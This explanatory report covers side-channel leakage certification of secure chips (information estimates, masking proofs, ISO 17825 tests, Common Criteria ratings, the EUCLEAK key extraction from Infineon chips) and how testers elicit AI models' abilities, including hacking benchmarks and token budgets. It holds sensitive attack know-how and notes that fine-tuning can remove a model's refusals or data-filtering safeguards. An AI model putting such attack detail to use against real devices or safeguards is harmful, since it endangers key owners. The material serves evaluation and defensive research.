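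The test for assumption error compares real traces with simulated ones drawn from the model. It computes the distances between pairs of simulated traces and the distances between simulated and real traces. Using distances reduces traces with many points to one number per pair, which is much easier to test. If the model is right, both sets of distances follow the same distribution. Even a perfect model will show some mismatch by chance, so the test also calculates how much to expect for the number of traces available. A larger mismatch points to assumption error.

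With up to 1,000 traces per value, they found no assumption error in the templates, but the simpler model failed the test for some byte values.

If a model passes, any assumption error is too small to distinguish from the estimation error, so a better type of model would bring no noticeable gain with the traces the laboratory has. The evaluator can use this result to decide whether to spend more time on the model, but it depends on the number of traces. Durvaux and colleagues expect most models to fail eventually as that number grows. They also found no way to convert the number of traces at which a model fails into a number of lost bits.

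The test takes a lot of computing. Durvaux, Standaert and Merino Del Pozo, in *Towards Easy Leakage Certification*, offer a faster one that compares summary statistics of the real and simulated measurements, such as their averages and variances. Comparing only two information values, as they had first hoped to do, can't work because a larger variance may compensate for a model's wrong averages. The faster test needs some extra assumptions about how the leakage behaves, but it gives the evaluator a rough idea of how much information a wrong model loses.

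Neither test covers parts of the trace that the evaluator left out of the model. In the two-share example, an evaluator who models only the first reading has a perfect model of it, because that reading is a coin toss whatever the secret is. The PI and the MI of that reading are both 0, and certification succeeds. The missing 0.32 bits are in the combination of the two readings.

### Upper limits on the leak

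PI gives a lower limit on the leak, but a manufacturer who wants to claim security needs an upper one. Bronchain, Hendrickx and colleagues (2019), in *Leakage Certification Revisited*, supplied both, and so gave leakage certification its first quantitative tools. They used a third quantity, the hypothetical information (HI), which is what a device would leak if it behaved exactly as the model predicts:

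HI(*Y*; *L*; m) = H(*Y*) + Σ m(*y*, *l*) log₂ m(*y* | *l*)

In this formula the real chip no longer appears, so the HI of a wrong model can be far from the truth. It becomes a useful upper limit when the model is the empirical distribution, which is just a table of how often each measurement occurred with each secret value. Such a table treats every accident of the sample as a real pattern, and it therefore overstates the leak on average:

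PI ≤ MI ≤ average HI of the table

The overstatement shrinks as the number of traces grows, and in the limit the HI equals the MI.

The upper limit has conditions that the lower one doesn't. The evaluator must know how likely each secret value is, which is easy for a randomly chosen key. The upper limit holds on average over many sets of profiling traces, so a single set may give a value that is too low. And it holds only for the table, which quickly becomes too large to fill.

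Masure and colleagues showed that the average overstatement is at most *B* × *Q* / *N*, where *B* is the number of different measurements the equipment can record, *Q* the number of secret values and *N* the number of traces. Suppose there are 16 secret values and the equipment distinguishes 16 levels at each point of the trace. For one point, 25,600 traces are enough to guarantee an average overstatement of at most 0.01 bits. For four points, *B* is 16⁴ = 65,536, and the same guarantee takes about 105 million traces. With fewer traces, the table still gives an upper limit, but it is too high to be much use to the evaluator. Since the information in a masked chip is spread over several points, this problem is worst for the chips that most need a good evaluation.

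Bronchain and colleagues suggested using the HI of a simpler model, such as one with bell-shaped noise, and conjectured that it would at least never fall below the PI of the same model. Masure and colleagues found a counterexample in a simulated two-share device. With a lot of noise, the HI and the PI both approached the true MI. With less noise, both stayed below the true MI, and in some cases the HI settled below the PI. An evaluator who treated the HI as an upper limit would have understated the leak.

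#### Training information

As a replacement, Masure and colleagues proposed the training information, which is a model's score on the same traces the evaluator used to build it. The evaluator chooses the model that best fits those traces, so its score on them is too high on average. The average score is therefore an upper limit on what any model of the same type could extract from the chip, however many profiling traces the evaluator used to build it.

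A laboratory can use this limit together with the PI to check a claim such as "this chip leaks less than 0.1 bits per trace". If the PI is above 0.1, the claim is false. If the training information is below 0.1, no model of that type can extract 0.1 bits per trace. If 0.1 lies between the two, the laboratory needs more traces. The gap between the two values shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of traces, so the laboratory can predict early how many it will need. Using public measurements of an unprotected AES chip, Masure and colleagues found that about 100,000 traces are enough to determine whether simple linear models can extract 0.1 bits per trace, and that an evaluator could have predicted this number from about 10,000.

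The limit applies to only one type of model. In a simulation of masked software, a neural network could learn more than templates could, although it needed at least a hundred times as many traces. A laboratory that had tested only templates would have had a limit that was correct for templates but did not apply to the neural network.

Chowdhury, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Leakage Certification Made Simple*, estimate the MI itself from the distances between each measurement and its nearest neighbours. In simulations where the true MI was known, this method was more accurate than the earlier estimators. They then applied it to 30 points of the traces from an unprotected AES chip, on which they had trained two neural networks. Both networks were far from extracting all the available information, which shows that a trained network can fall well short of the best attack even when the chip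 has no protection.

The estimate approaches the true value as the number of traces grows. This is a weaker guarantee than an upper limit, since the estimate from a given set of traces could be too low. The nearest-neighbour search also makes it slow to compute.

### Where the right key stands in the list

An attack that recovers AES keys byte by byte ends with 16 lists of scores, one for each byte, covering that byte's 256 candidates. If the right candidate leads every list, the attacker has the key. Otherwise the attacker can try whole keys in order of combined score, a method called key enumeration. An attacker who gives up after 2^40 keys can't tell whether the right key was at position 2^45 or 2^80.

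An evaluator who knows the key can find its position without searching. They only have to work out how many of the 2^128 possible keys score higher than the right one. Standaert describes a way to do this with histograms:

1. The evaluator sorts the 256 scores for each byte into narrow bins, which gives one histogram per byte. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so a whole key's score is the sum of its byte scores.
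2. They combine the histograms for two bytes into one that covers all 65,536 pairs. To count the pairs with a total score of 10, for example, they multiply the number of first bytes that score 3 by the number of second bytes that score 7, do the same for every other way of making 10, and add the results. Mathematicians call this operation a convolution.
3. They add the other bytes one at a time, until a single histogram covers all 2^128 keys.
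4. They count the keys in the bins above the right key's score.

Sorting scores into bins rounds them, so the evaluator gets lower and upper limits on the position instead of an exact number. With fine enough bins, the limits differ by less than a factor of two (one bit), and the calculation is almost instantaneous.

Rank estimation accounts for attackers with more computing power than the evaluator, but not for attackers with a better model, because the scores come from the evaluator's own attack. With the same traces, a better model might move the correct key from position 2^80 to the top of the list.

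The position also varies from one set of traces to another, so evaluators have to summarise many attacks, and the choice of summary matters. If half the attacks put the right key first and the other half put it at position 2^100, the average position is about 2^99. An evaluator who looked only at the average could judge the chip very secure, even though half the attacks recover its key. Béguinot and Rioul (2025), in *From Information Leakage to Rank Statistics in Side-Channel Attacks*, bound several such summaries, including averages and medians, in terms of MI, because estimating the summaries directly takes longer as chips become more secure.

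### Proofs for masked chips

Designers would like to claim security levels that are too high to test directly. Standaert's 2021 lecture puts the limit of standard practice at around 2^30 measurements. If a chip survives that many, the laboratory can't tell from the result whether an attack would take 2^40 or 2^80.

For masked chips, mathematical proofs can take over where testing stops. Standaert gives the central result in a simplified form:

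MI(*Y*; *L*) < MI(*Yᵢ*; *Lᵢ*)^*d*

Here *d* is the number of shares, and the right-hand side is the information the measurements give about a single share, raised to the power *d*. The best attack needs a number of measurements inversely proportional to the MI, so that number grows exponentially with the number of shares. If the shares are noisy enough and leak independently, an evaluator can therefore measure one share and calculate the security of the whole. Measuring one share is about as easy as evaluating an unprotected chip.

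The two-share example shows that the simplified formula leaves out a constant. Each reading gives 1 − h(0.1), or about 0.53 bits, about its own share. The square of 0.53 is 0.28, which is a little less than the 0.32 bits that the pair really leaks. Calculating the leak for more shares, and for noisier readings, also shows why the noise condition matters:

| Number of shares | Leak in bits, if 10% of readings are wrong | Leak in bits, if 40% of readings are wrong |
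|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 0.53 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.0012 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.000046 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.0000018 |

Each extra share divides the leak by about 25 when the error rate is 40%, but by only about 1.6 when it is 10%. At the lower rate, adding three shares would make the attack only about four times as long. The low-noise chip in the ANSSI case was in a similar position.

The table covers only shares that a chip stores, but the chip also has to compute with them to encrypt anything. Multiplying two masked values means combining every share of one with every share of the other, so the number of intermediate values grows with the square of the number of shares, which gives the attacker more to measure.

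#### How the proof works

Masure's *Side-channel Analysis of Cryptographic Implementations* (2025) presents a proof that accounts for these intermediate values. The proof starts from a noise level δ, which limits how far, on average, a measurement of any one intermediate value can shift the attacker's probabilities for that value.

The proof then replaces the real attacker with a stronger and simpler one, who learns each intermediate value exactly with a small probability ε and otherwise learns nothing about it. If ε is large enough, this attacker can use what they learn to simulate everything the real attacker measures. The ε needed is at most δ × |F|, where |F| is the number of possible values (256 for a byte). The simpler attacker can therefore do at least as well as the real one, so any limit on the simpler attacker also applies to the real one.

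The simpler attacker needs at least *d* intermediate values to learn anything about the secret. If there are ℓ intermediate values in total, the probability of getting at least *d* of them is at most (e × ℓ × ε / *d*)^*d*, where e is about 2.718. Since ℓ grows with *d*², Masure derives a bound of the form (constant × *d* × δ × |F|)^*d* for a single masked computation.

This bound is much weaker than the simplified formula suggests. For a computation on bytes with exactly *d*² intermediate values and a δ of 0.0001, the bound is about 0.006 with four shares and about 0.009 with eight, so doubling the number of shares slightly weakens the guarantee. If δ is ten times smaller, the bound falls from about 6 × 10⁻⁷ with four shares to about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ with eight. Adding shares helps only if the noise is already high enough, and the proof requires more noise as the number of shares and |F| increase.

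Researchers have been working on both factors. Masure cites a 2021 construction by Belaïd, Rivain and Taleb in which the required noise doesn't depend on the number of shares, and a 2024 result by Brian, Dziembowski and Faust that removes the dependence on |F|. In April 2025, Masure still described the extension from one computation to a whole circuit as work in progress.

A proof covers future attacks, unlike an evaluation based on current ones, but Masure notes that the proof may be too pessimistic. A chip that misses the noise level a proof requires might still be secure, in which case the designer adds shares the chip didn't need. In 2021 Standaert tentatively estimated that industry was using two to four shares.

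### When shares do not leak independently

The proofs also require that each measurement depend on one share or one intermediate value at a time. Real circuits can violate this, for example through glitches, which Standaert lists among the physical effects that recombine shares, citing research going back to 2005. A glitch happens when signals reach part of a circuit at slightly different times, so that a wire briefly takes an unintended value that may depend on several shares at once.

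A small violation is enough to cancel the benefit of masking. With four shares and 40% of readings wrong, the chip in the table should leak 0.0000018 bits. Suppose a glitch also exposes the recombined secret bit, and an attacker misreads it 40% of the time too. That reading alone gives 0.029 bits, about 16,000 times as much as all four shares should give together, and adding a fifth share would not reduce it.

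An evaluator who measured one share and relied on the proof would miss this leak. The share would give 0.029 bits about its own value with or without the glitch, so the calculation would still give 0.0000018 bits for the whole chip.

Standaert recommends testing the assumptions on every device and using attacks on reduced versions of a design to support the proof for the full version. For example, an attack on a version with two shares may be feasible when an attack on the version with four is not. Testing the smaller version could still miss a glitch that occurs only in the larger circuit.

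## Devices that passed their tests and were broken later

Buyers of secure chips usually see a certificate from an official body that relied on a laboratory's tests, rather than an estimate of how much information the chip leaks. Under the Common Criteria, laboratories attack the chip and rate how difficult each successful attack was. The American standard FIPS 140-3 builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. Under that standard's companion, ISO/IEC 17825, laboratories instead test ciphers such as AES for statistical signs of a leak, without trying to recover the key.

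Either route can pass a chip that leaks. One timing leak survived about 80 Common Criteria evaluations over 14 years.

### How the Common Criteria rate an attack

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes the rating rules for smart cards in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The rules divide an attack into identification and exploitation. Identification is developing the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is repeating it on another copy of the device, and the rules assume that a different attacker does this using the first attacker's written instructions.

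Each part earns points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, number of devices and equipment it takes. More points mean a harder attack. Take a hypothetical attack that an expert develops in more than a month, using public information and laboratory equipment that costs between €10,000 and €200,000:

| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month: 5 | Less than a week: 4 |
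| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Devices needed | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Practice devices with known keys | On public sale: 0 | Not applicable |
| Total | 13 | 12 |

The attack scores 25. A chip counts as resistant to attackers with "high" potential only if every successful attack scores at least 31, so this attack alone would rule out the top rating, however many others had failed. A score of 25 to 30 gives a rating of "moderate", and 15 or less gives no rating.

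The laboratory has limited time to find such an attack. ENISA estimates that testing takes about three person-months for a new chip and one to three for a product built on an already certified chip. Evaluators must consider a catalogue of known attacks, and the rules encourage them to look for new ones. They don't have to finish every attack they start, and can estimate how long the rest of an attack would take if the results so far support it. The developer may challenge the score. If the parties can't agree, the certification body decides.

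The rules also have evaluators score an attack twice if they used a device with a known key or with some protections switched off. They score it once as they carried it out, with extra points for the special device, and once as an outsider would have to do it. Usually the lower score counts. But evaluators disregard the attack if it is impractical without the special device, that device isn't publicly available, and the developer formally states that ordinary users have no access to the function in question. A worst-case evaluation would count such an attack.

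In Europe these rules are now part of the EUCC, an EU-wide certification scheme. According to ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme*, the European Commission adopted the scheme in January 2024 and finalized the current version of the rating rules in December 2025. Certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025, at two levels, "substantial" and "high". The testing company atsec describes the change as the end of the national schemes.

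### A test that looks for leaks without attacking

The detection test in ISO/IEC 17825 is based on a method that Cryptography Research, now part of Rambus, proposed in 2011. The laboratory records the device's power use while it encrypts one fixed input thousands of times, and then while it encrypts random inputs with the same key. If power use does not depend on the data, the two sets of traces should have the same average at every moment. Other versions of the test sort the traces by a value inside the cipher.

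Some difference will always appear by chance, so the laboratory compares the difference with the noise. Welch's t-test does this with the formula

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the two averages at one point of the trace, s₁² and s₂² the variances, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of traces. The 2011 method reports a leak when t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. At a point that doesn't leak, chance alone produces such a value less than once in 100,000 tests. The threshold has to be that strict because the laboratory repeats the test at every point, and a trace may have thousands or millions of them.

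A strict threshold raises the miss rate. Suppose the true averages at one point differ by 0.05 standard deviations, and the laboratory has 10,000 traces, half in each set. The denominator of the t formula is then √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.02 standard deviations, so the expected t is 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5. Noise scatters the actual t around that value with a standard deviation of about 1. For t to reach the threshold of 4.5, noise has to add at least 2, which happens about 2.3% of the time.

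With 100,000 traces, the expected t is 7.9 and the test misses the leak 0.03% of the time, down from about 98%. With 32,400 traces, it misses the leak half the time. A report that no leak was found means little unless it also gives the number of traces and the size of leak the test could have detected with that many.

To reduce false alarms, the 2011 method has the laboratory run the test on two separate sets of measurements and fail the device only if both show a difference at the same point and in the same direction. This makes the test more likely to miss a real leak. If each run has a 50% chance of finding a leak, the chance that both find it is 25%.

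#### What the test misses

In *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* (2019), Whitnall and Oswald calculated these error rates for the standard's 2016 edition, which required 10,000 traces at security level 3 and 100,000 at level 4, the highest. To learn what size of leak matters in practice, they recovered keys from three easily attacked AES devices and measured the leak at the points where the attack had worked. The smallest leaks were about 0.04 standard deviations. A single test needs about 32,500 traces to find a leak of that size with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss.

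A test has more chances to detect leakage when a device leaks at many points. Whitnall and Oswald modelled a device with 30 leaking points of this size. Under the rules of the 2016 edition, with the repeated run, the laboratory would find at least one of them about 93% of the time at level 3 and almost always at level 4. For leaks of 0.001 standard deviations, the detection rate fell to about 2% at level 3 and 3% at level 4. Leaks that small can matter, because other researchers have broken masked hardware with up to 500 million traces.

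The 2016 edition also had the opposite fault, because it allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, far more than the threshold of 4.5 implies. A device with no leak and traces only 600 points long had a more than 50% chance of failing, even with the repeated run. Whitnall and Oswald concluded that a laboratory following the text exactly would fail nearly every device. A stricter threshold solves this, but the laboratory then needs more traces to keep the miss rate down. For protected hardware with one leaking point in 1,000, they estimated that the number of traces needed rises from about 81,000 to about 250,000.

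More traces do not help if the test cannot detect that kind of leak. For example, suppose a chip handles both shares of a masked bit at once and uses one unit of power for each share that is 1. When the secret is 0, the shares are (0,0) or (1,1), so the chip uses either 0 or 2 units, 1 on average. When the secret is 1, exactly one share is 1, so the chip always uses 1 unit. The averages are equal, so a t-test on them finds no leak, even with a billion traces. An attacker who looks at how much the power varies can read the secret after a few measurements.

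In 2018, Standaert gave an example of a realistic masking scheme that looked very safe under the t-test but was easy to break. He concluded that the test result alone can be unrelated to a device's actual security.

The number of traces needed to detect a leak is also a poor guide to security. Attackers use a tool made for one weakness, while the detection test looks for any difference anywhere. Whitnall and Oswald therefore expect attacks to need fewer traces than detection does. An attacker might recover the key from a device that passed with 100,000 traces while using fewer traces than the test did.

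#### The case for the test

The detection test was a response to one of the weaknesses of attack-based evaluation. The list of known attacks keeps growing, so no laboratory can try them all, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones matter for a given chip. A detection test doesn't depend on choosing the right attack, and it may also reveal a leak that nobody yet knows how to exploit.

The current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), calls its approach "push-button", meaning technically sound, repeatable and moderate in cost. Two laboratories that follow it should get similar results, unlike laboratories that ran the black-box tests Kocher criticised. The standard is also on public sale, while the Common Criteria list of attacks is confidential.

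BSI Knowledge, the catalogue of the British Standards Institution, lists the 2024 edition as current. In its new introduction, ISO/IEC rate the achievable assurance as low to medium and rule out a high level, because testers work without inside knowledge of the device. The required tests cover only attacks that use one point of the trace at a time. Tests for template attacks and for attacks that combine several points are optional. Attackers with more resources may still succeed against a device that has passed.

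The 2024 edition revised the test methods, so the error rates that Whitnall and Oswald calculated apply only to the earlier edition. They also want evaluators to state the rates of false alarms and misses, the smallest leak the test could detect, and what it did not cover, and this advice applies to any such test.

### EUCLEAK

Common Criteria laboratories have more access and freedom than the detection test allows, and their top rating is a much stronger claim than a pass on that test. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) showed that many chips with that rating had a serious timing leak.

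The chips come from Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure elements, which are small processors that store keys and compute with them. One Infineon chip is inside the YubiKey 5, a device that people plug into a computer to sign in to websites. To prove the user's identity, the chip signs a message from the website with a private key that never leaves the chip. The signature method, ECDSA, needs a fresh secret random number for each signature. Anyone who learns that number for a single signature can calculate the private key.

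To produce a signature, the chip computes the modular inverse of a secret random number. The time Infineon's cryptographic library took to do this depended on the numbers involved. The library first multiplied the secret number by a random mask to hide it, but the mask was too short to protect it fully. Roche recovered the private key from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. With that key, an attacker can make a working clone of the device for the victim's account.

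#### What the attack needed

The attacker needs the device for a few minutes and has to open its plastic case to get a probe near the chip. Opening the case of a YubiKey 5C took minutes with one method and seconds with another, but Roche did not study how to close it again without the owner noticing. If the website also asks for a password, the attacker needs that too. The calculations afterwards took about 24 hours, and Roche estimates that better software would cut this to under an hour.

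The basic equipment cost about €10,000, including a computer. For the YubiKey, Roche used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000 to the cost, but was confident that the cheaper one would have been good enough.

Finding the leak was much harder than exploiting it. A profiled attack requires a practice device, so Roche began with a smart card from another manufacturer, Feitian, which contained a similar Infineon chip and let users load their own keys. Roche first looked for a weakness in the main elliptic-curve calculation and found none. In 2023 a first version of the attack on the inversion also failed, and Roche closed the project that summer. Work resumed in early 2024, and the attack succeeded on the Feitian card in March and on a YubiKey in April, about two years after the project began, with long pauses in between. If the project had stayed closed, its failure would have looked like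 evidence that the chip could withstand an expert.

Others could repeat the attack much faster. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced it in two weeks with equipment made in its own laboratory. The rating rules are meant to capture this difference between identification and exploitation.

#### Which products it affected

NinjaLab, the French company where Roche works, lists as vulnerable every Infineon security chip that runs any version of Infineon's own library that existed at the time. These include all YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7 and Infineon's TPMs, which protect the start-up process of many computers. Electronic passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars also use Infineon chips, but Roche had not tested whether the attack works on any of them. The finding does not apply to the libraries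 that some large card manufacturers write themselves.

Roche reported the vulnerability to the companies and the German and French certification bodies in April 2024, more than four months before publishing. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new firmware in May. Owners of older YubiKeys can't install it because the firmware is not upgradable. Roche still advises them to keep using the devices, since they protect against phishing, which is far more common than an attack that requires stealing the device and measuring it with an oscilloscope.

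In July, Infineon told Roche that it had a working patch with a longer mask, and offered a patched chip for testing. Roche declined because it would be hard to verify Infineon's description of the fix without the source code. That check was left to the certification laboratories, which see the code.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had certified many of the affected chips. It later said, in answers for heise online's *EUCLEAK*, that it had issued three new certificates for TPMs with corrected software and had found that the German identity card was not vulnerable. It was still analysing other products that contain Infineon chips. It said some of these could get updates, while others might need to be handled through risk management.

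### Why so many evaluations missed the leak

In its answers to heise online, the agency discussed updates and recertification but not why the evaluations had missed the leak. Roche counts about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at level 4 for the TPMs and level 5, the highest, for the other chips. There were also almost 30 certificate maintenances, in which a certification body extends a certificate to a changed product.

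The laboratories may have missed the vulnerability because nobody had published an attack of this kind. Lack of access is an unlikely explanation, since they could read the source code. The library used the extended Euclidean algorithm, a standard way of computing inverses. Researchers had attacked a variant of it, but Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on the version Infineon used. A 2020 paper that Roche quotes said that people considered this version safe because no one had shown an attack. Evaluators working through a list of known attacks would not have found this one on it. They might still have noticed, as Roche did, that the running time varied, but such variation does not always allow an attack, and Roche took two years to show that it did here.

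The 80 passes are also much weaker evidence than 80 separate attempts by people with different ideas would be. If each of 80 laboratories had independently had a 10% chance of finding the leak, the chance that all of them would miss it was 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. Either every evaluation had a very small chance of success, or their failures had a common cause, which there is good reason to suspect. Many of the certificates were renewals for the same chip, in one case seven of them, often with the same version of the library. Evaluators of products built on a certified chip rely on the chip's existing certificate, and ENISA tells them not to repeat the earlier evaluation.

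#### What the certificates had claimed

A level 5 Common Criteria certificate means that attackers with high potential should fail, not that the chip has no leaks. Roche's attack roughly resembles the hypothetical one that scored 25 points. It took an expert more than a month to develop, with specialised equipment and a practice card that anyone could buy, and it takes a few days at most to repeat. An official rating might differ by several points, but 25 is well below the 31 that level 5 requires. If the estimate is right, the level 5 certificates were wrong. The TPM certificates were at level 4, which covers resistance only to attackers with moderate potential, and a score of 25 would just meet that requirement.

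Certified devices had failed before. Roche calls ROCA (2017) and TPM-Fail (2020) the most important attacks of recent years. ROCA recovered private keys because Infineon's library had generated them badly, and TPM-Fail used timing leaks in TPMs. In 2021 NinjaLab extracted a key from Google's Titan security key, which contained an older NXP chip, after about ten hours with the device.

### How a certificate ages

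The rating rules account for attacks becoming easier over time. When someone invents an attack, the time and expertise spent inventing it count towards its score. The certification body then sets a date after which they no longer count. In the 25-point example, developing the attack earned 10 points for time and expertise. An evaluator who uses the same attack on a new chip after that date can give points for adapting it but not for inventing it, so the score could drop to as low as 15, which is too low for any rating.

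Cheaper equipment can also lower the score. ENISA classes equipment mainly by purchase price, and anything up to €10,000 is "standard". If the tools for the example attack fell below that price, the score would drop by another 4 points. Roche's basic setup already cost close to €10,000.

New evaluations take these changes into account, but devices already in use keep the protection they were built with. Usually nobody can update a secure chip's cryptographic library after the chip is sold, so a vulnerable device stays vulnerable until its owner replaces it. The EUCC does require monitoring and vulnerability management while a certificate is valid. ENISA also urges laboratories to use the newest draft of the rating rules before it becomes binding, which keeps new certificates closer to current attacks.

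AI may speed up this ageing, because it could reduce the time and expertise an attack takes. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists "agentic AI" as a new topic among the factors that determine how long it takes to find a vulnerability and build an attack. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack specialists at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure devices. The entry concerns software attacks, and the slides give no figure for how many points AI should take off a score.

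The evidence for side channels is about narrower tools. ENISA's catalogue already includes profiled attacks that use machine learning, and attackers could also use the low-effort automated attacks that researchers proposed for design teams in 2023. If such tools let a merely proficient attacker develop the example attack in less than a week, and let another proficient attacker repeat it, the attack's score on the same chip would fall from 25 to 17, near the bottom of the "basic" range.

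## How elicitation searches for an AI model's abilities, and how much it misses

A tester whose model fails a task can try again with different instructions, better tools, more attempts, a larger token budget or extra training. Each removes a different obstacle. A tester who leaves one out may miss an ability in every run for the same reason, much as about 80 evaluations of Infineon's chips missed the same timing leak.

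### What each part of the search can fix

| What the tester changes | Underperformance this can remove | What may still hold the model back |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model misread the task, answered too hastily or refused | It has no means of carrying out its plan |
| Tools and scaffold | The model couldn't run code, see its errors or keep track of its progress | It makes poor use of the tools |
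| Number of attempts | The model made an unlucky early choice | The same obstacle blocks every attempt |
| Token budget | The model ran out of tokens before it finished | It keeps repeating the same ideas |
| Weights, through fine-tuning | The model has a habit, such as refusing, that no prompt shifts | The training examples are too few or too unlike the task |

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it can't use a budget of millions of tokens unless the scaffold keeps a usable record of its earlier work. The AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) handled this with compaction, in which the model replaced the older part of the record with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. Without something like this, a tester who raised the budget might see no gain and wrongly conclude that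 the model had reached its limit.

Of the elicitation methods, fine-tuning can change a model the most, and its results are the hardest to interpret. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered the training data as a safeguard. The filtering worked, but AISI found that the protection would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning such a model probably teaches it a new ability instead of uncovering a hidden one, but the distinction matters little when assessing what a malicious user could do with the model.

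AISI does not list fine-tuning among its elicitation techniques, and its studies of token budgets leave the model's weights unchanged, so fine-tuning might bring out more ability than those studies found. The effect of fine-tuning is easier to judge on models that researchers have built to hide a known ability.

### AISI's checklist

In July 2025, AISI published a checklist for running its own elicitation experiments. Testers start with a baseline so they can tell how much a new prompt or scaffold adds. They also choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study.

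The checklist also covers the opposite error, overestimating a model's ability. If a tester tries fifty prompts on a set of tasks and reports the best prompt's score, that score will be too high because some of the prompt's advantage will be luck. Testers can avoid this by developing prompts on one set of tasks and reporting results on another, as long as the two sets are similar enough for the prompts to carry over.

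Another part of the checklist covers what AISI calls craftsmanship. Testers look for gross failures, such as a model misusing its tools, and fix them before trusting a score. They also work through the prompting techniques that might help. AISI regards the more intuitive parts of this work as still-developing norms and has a working group for them.

Researchers at AISI report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the same work. The record also helps anyone who later has to interpret a failure, because they can see what the testers tried.

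These steps make an experiment easier to reproduce and compare, but the tester can't use them to judge how far the result is from the model's best. Side-channel evaluators can estimate limits on how much information a chip leaks. The nearest equivalent in elicitation is a curve of the model's score against its token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the model could have done better.

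### Hacking exercises in 2024

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the player has to find a hidden string of characters by exploiting a weakness in a program or computer system. InterCode-CTF is a collection of these exercises at about high-school level. Earlier teams had published scores of 29% and 72% on it. Palisade Research, a non-profit, reached 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) using ordinary prompting, tools and repeated attempts, without elaborate engineering.

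The first result might have led readers to think that language models were poor at simple hacking. But the teams used different models, so better elicitation may not explain the whole difference between their results.

Models can now solve much harder exercises than these. AISI has a harder private collection, and no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI gave the models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt. The token budget matters much more on tasks this long than it did on InterCode-CTF.

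### What larger budgets reveal

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to pay for very long attempts. Many models soon lost track of the task or failed to recover from a mistake, so larger budgets mostly added cost without improving results. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* presented evidence that this had changed. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns.

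Both older and newer models did better with larger token budgets, and the newer ones made more use of the extra tokens. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that there were too few attempts to estimate the true success rates precisely.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to AISI's success rates, so later gains take far more tokens than earlier gains of the same size. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. On the same trend, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt to reach 60%.

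Budgets of 50 million tokens are affordable, however. An attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

#### Beyond hacking

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether larger budgets also help in other subjects. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 100 tasks from each of five public benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts, the software reported after each answer whether it was right (or, on the medical benchmark, its score). In the other five, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the largest budget that testers typically use.

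| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
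| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on its own points scale) |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks show small gains partly because testers already use large budgets for them. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which starts from a budget of 1 million tokens instead, performance on the same two benchmarks rises by about 25% by 10 million tokens. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends on the budget of the first attempt.

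McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether the curves had levelled off. They counted a curve as flat if, at the rate of improvement near the end of the test, a tenfold increase in budget would add less than one percentage point. None of the six TerminalBench curves was flat at 10 million tokens, and none of the ten curves from AISI's earlier results on 71 hacking tasks was flat at 50 million. For these benchmarks, the scores at even the largest budgets are therefore only lower limits on what the models could do.

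#### Longer tasks need more tokens

To see how large a budget a task requires, AISI looked at 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit. For each task, it took the fewest tokens that any AI agent had used to solve it and compared this with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens needed ≈ constant × (human time)^*k*, with *k* between about 0.7 and 1.0

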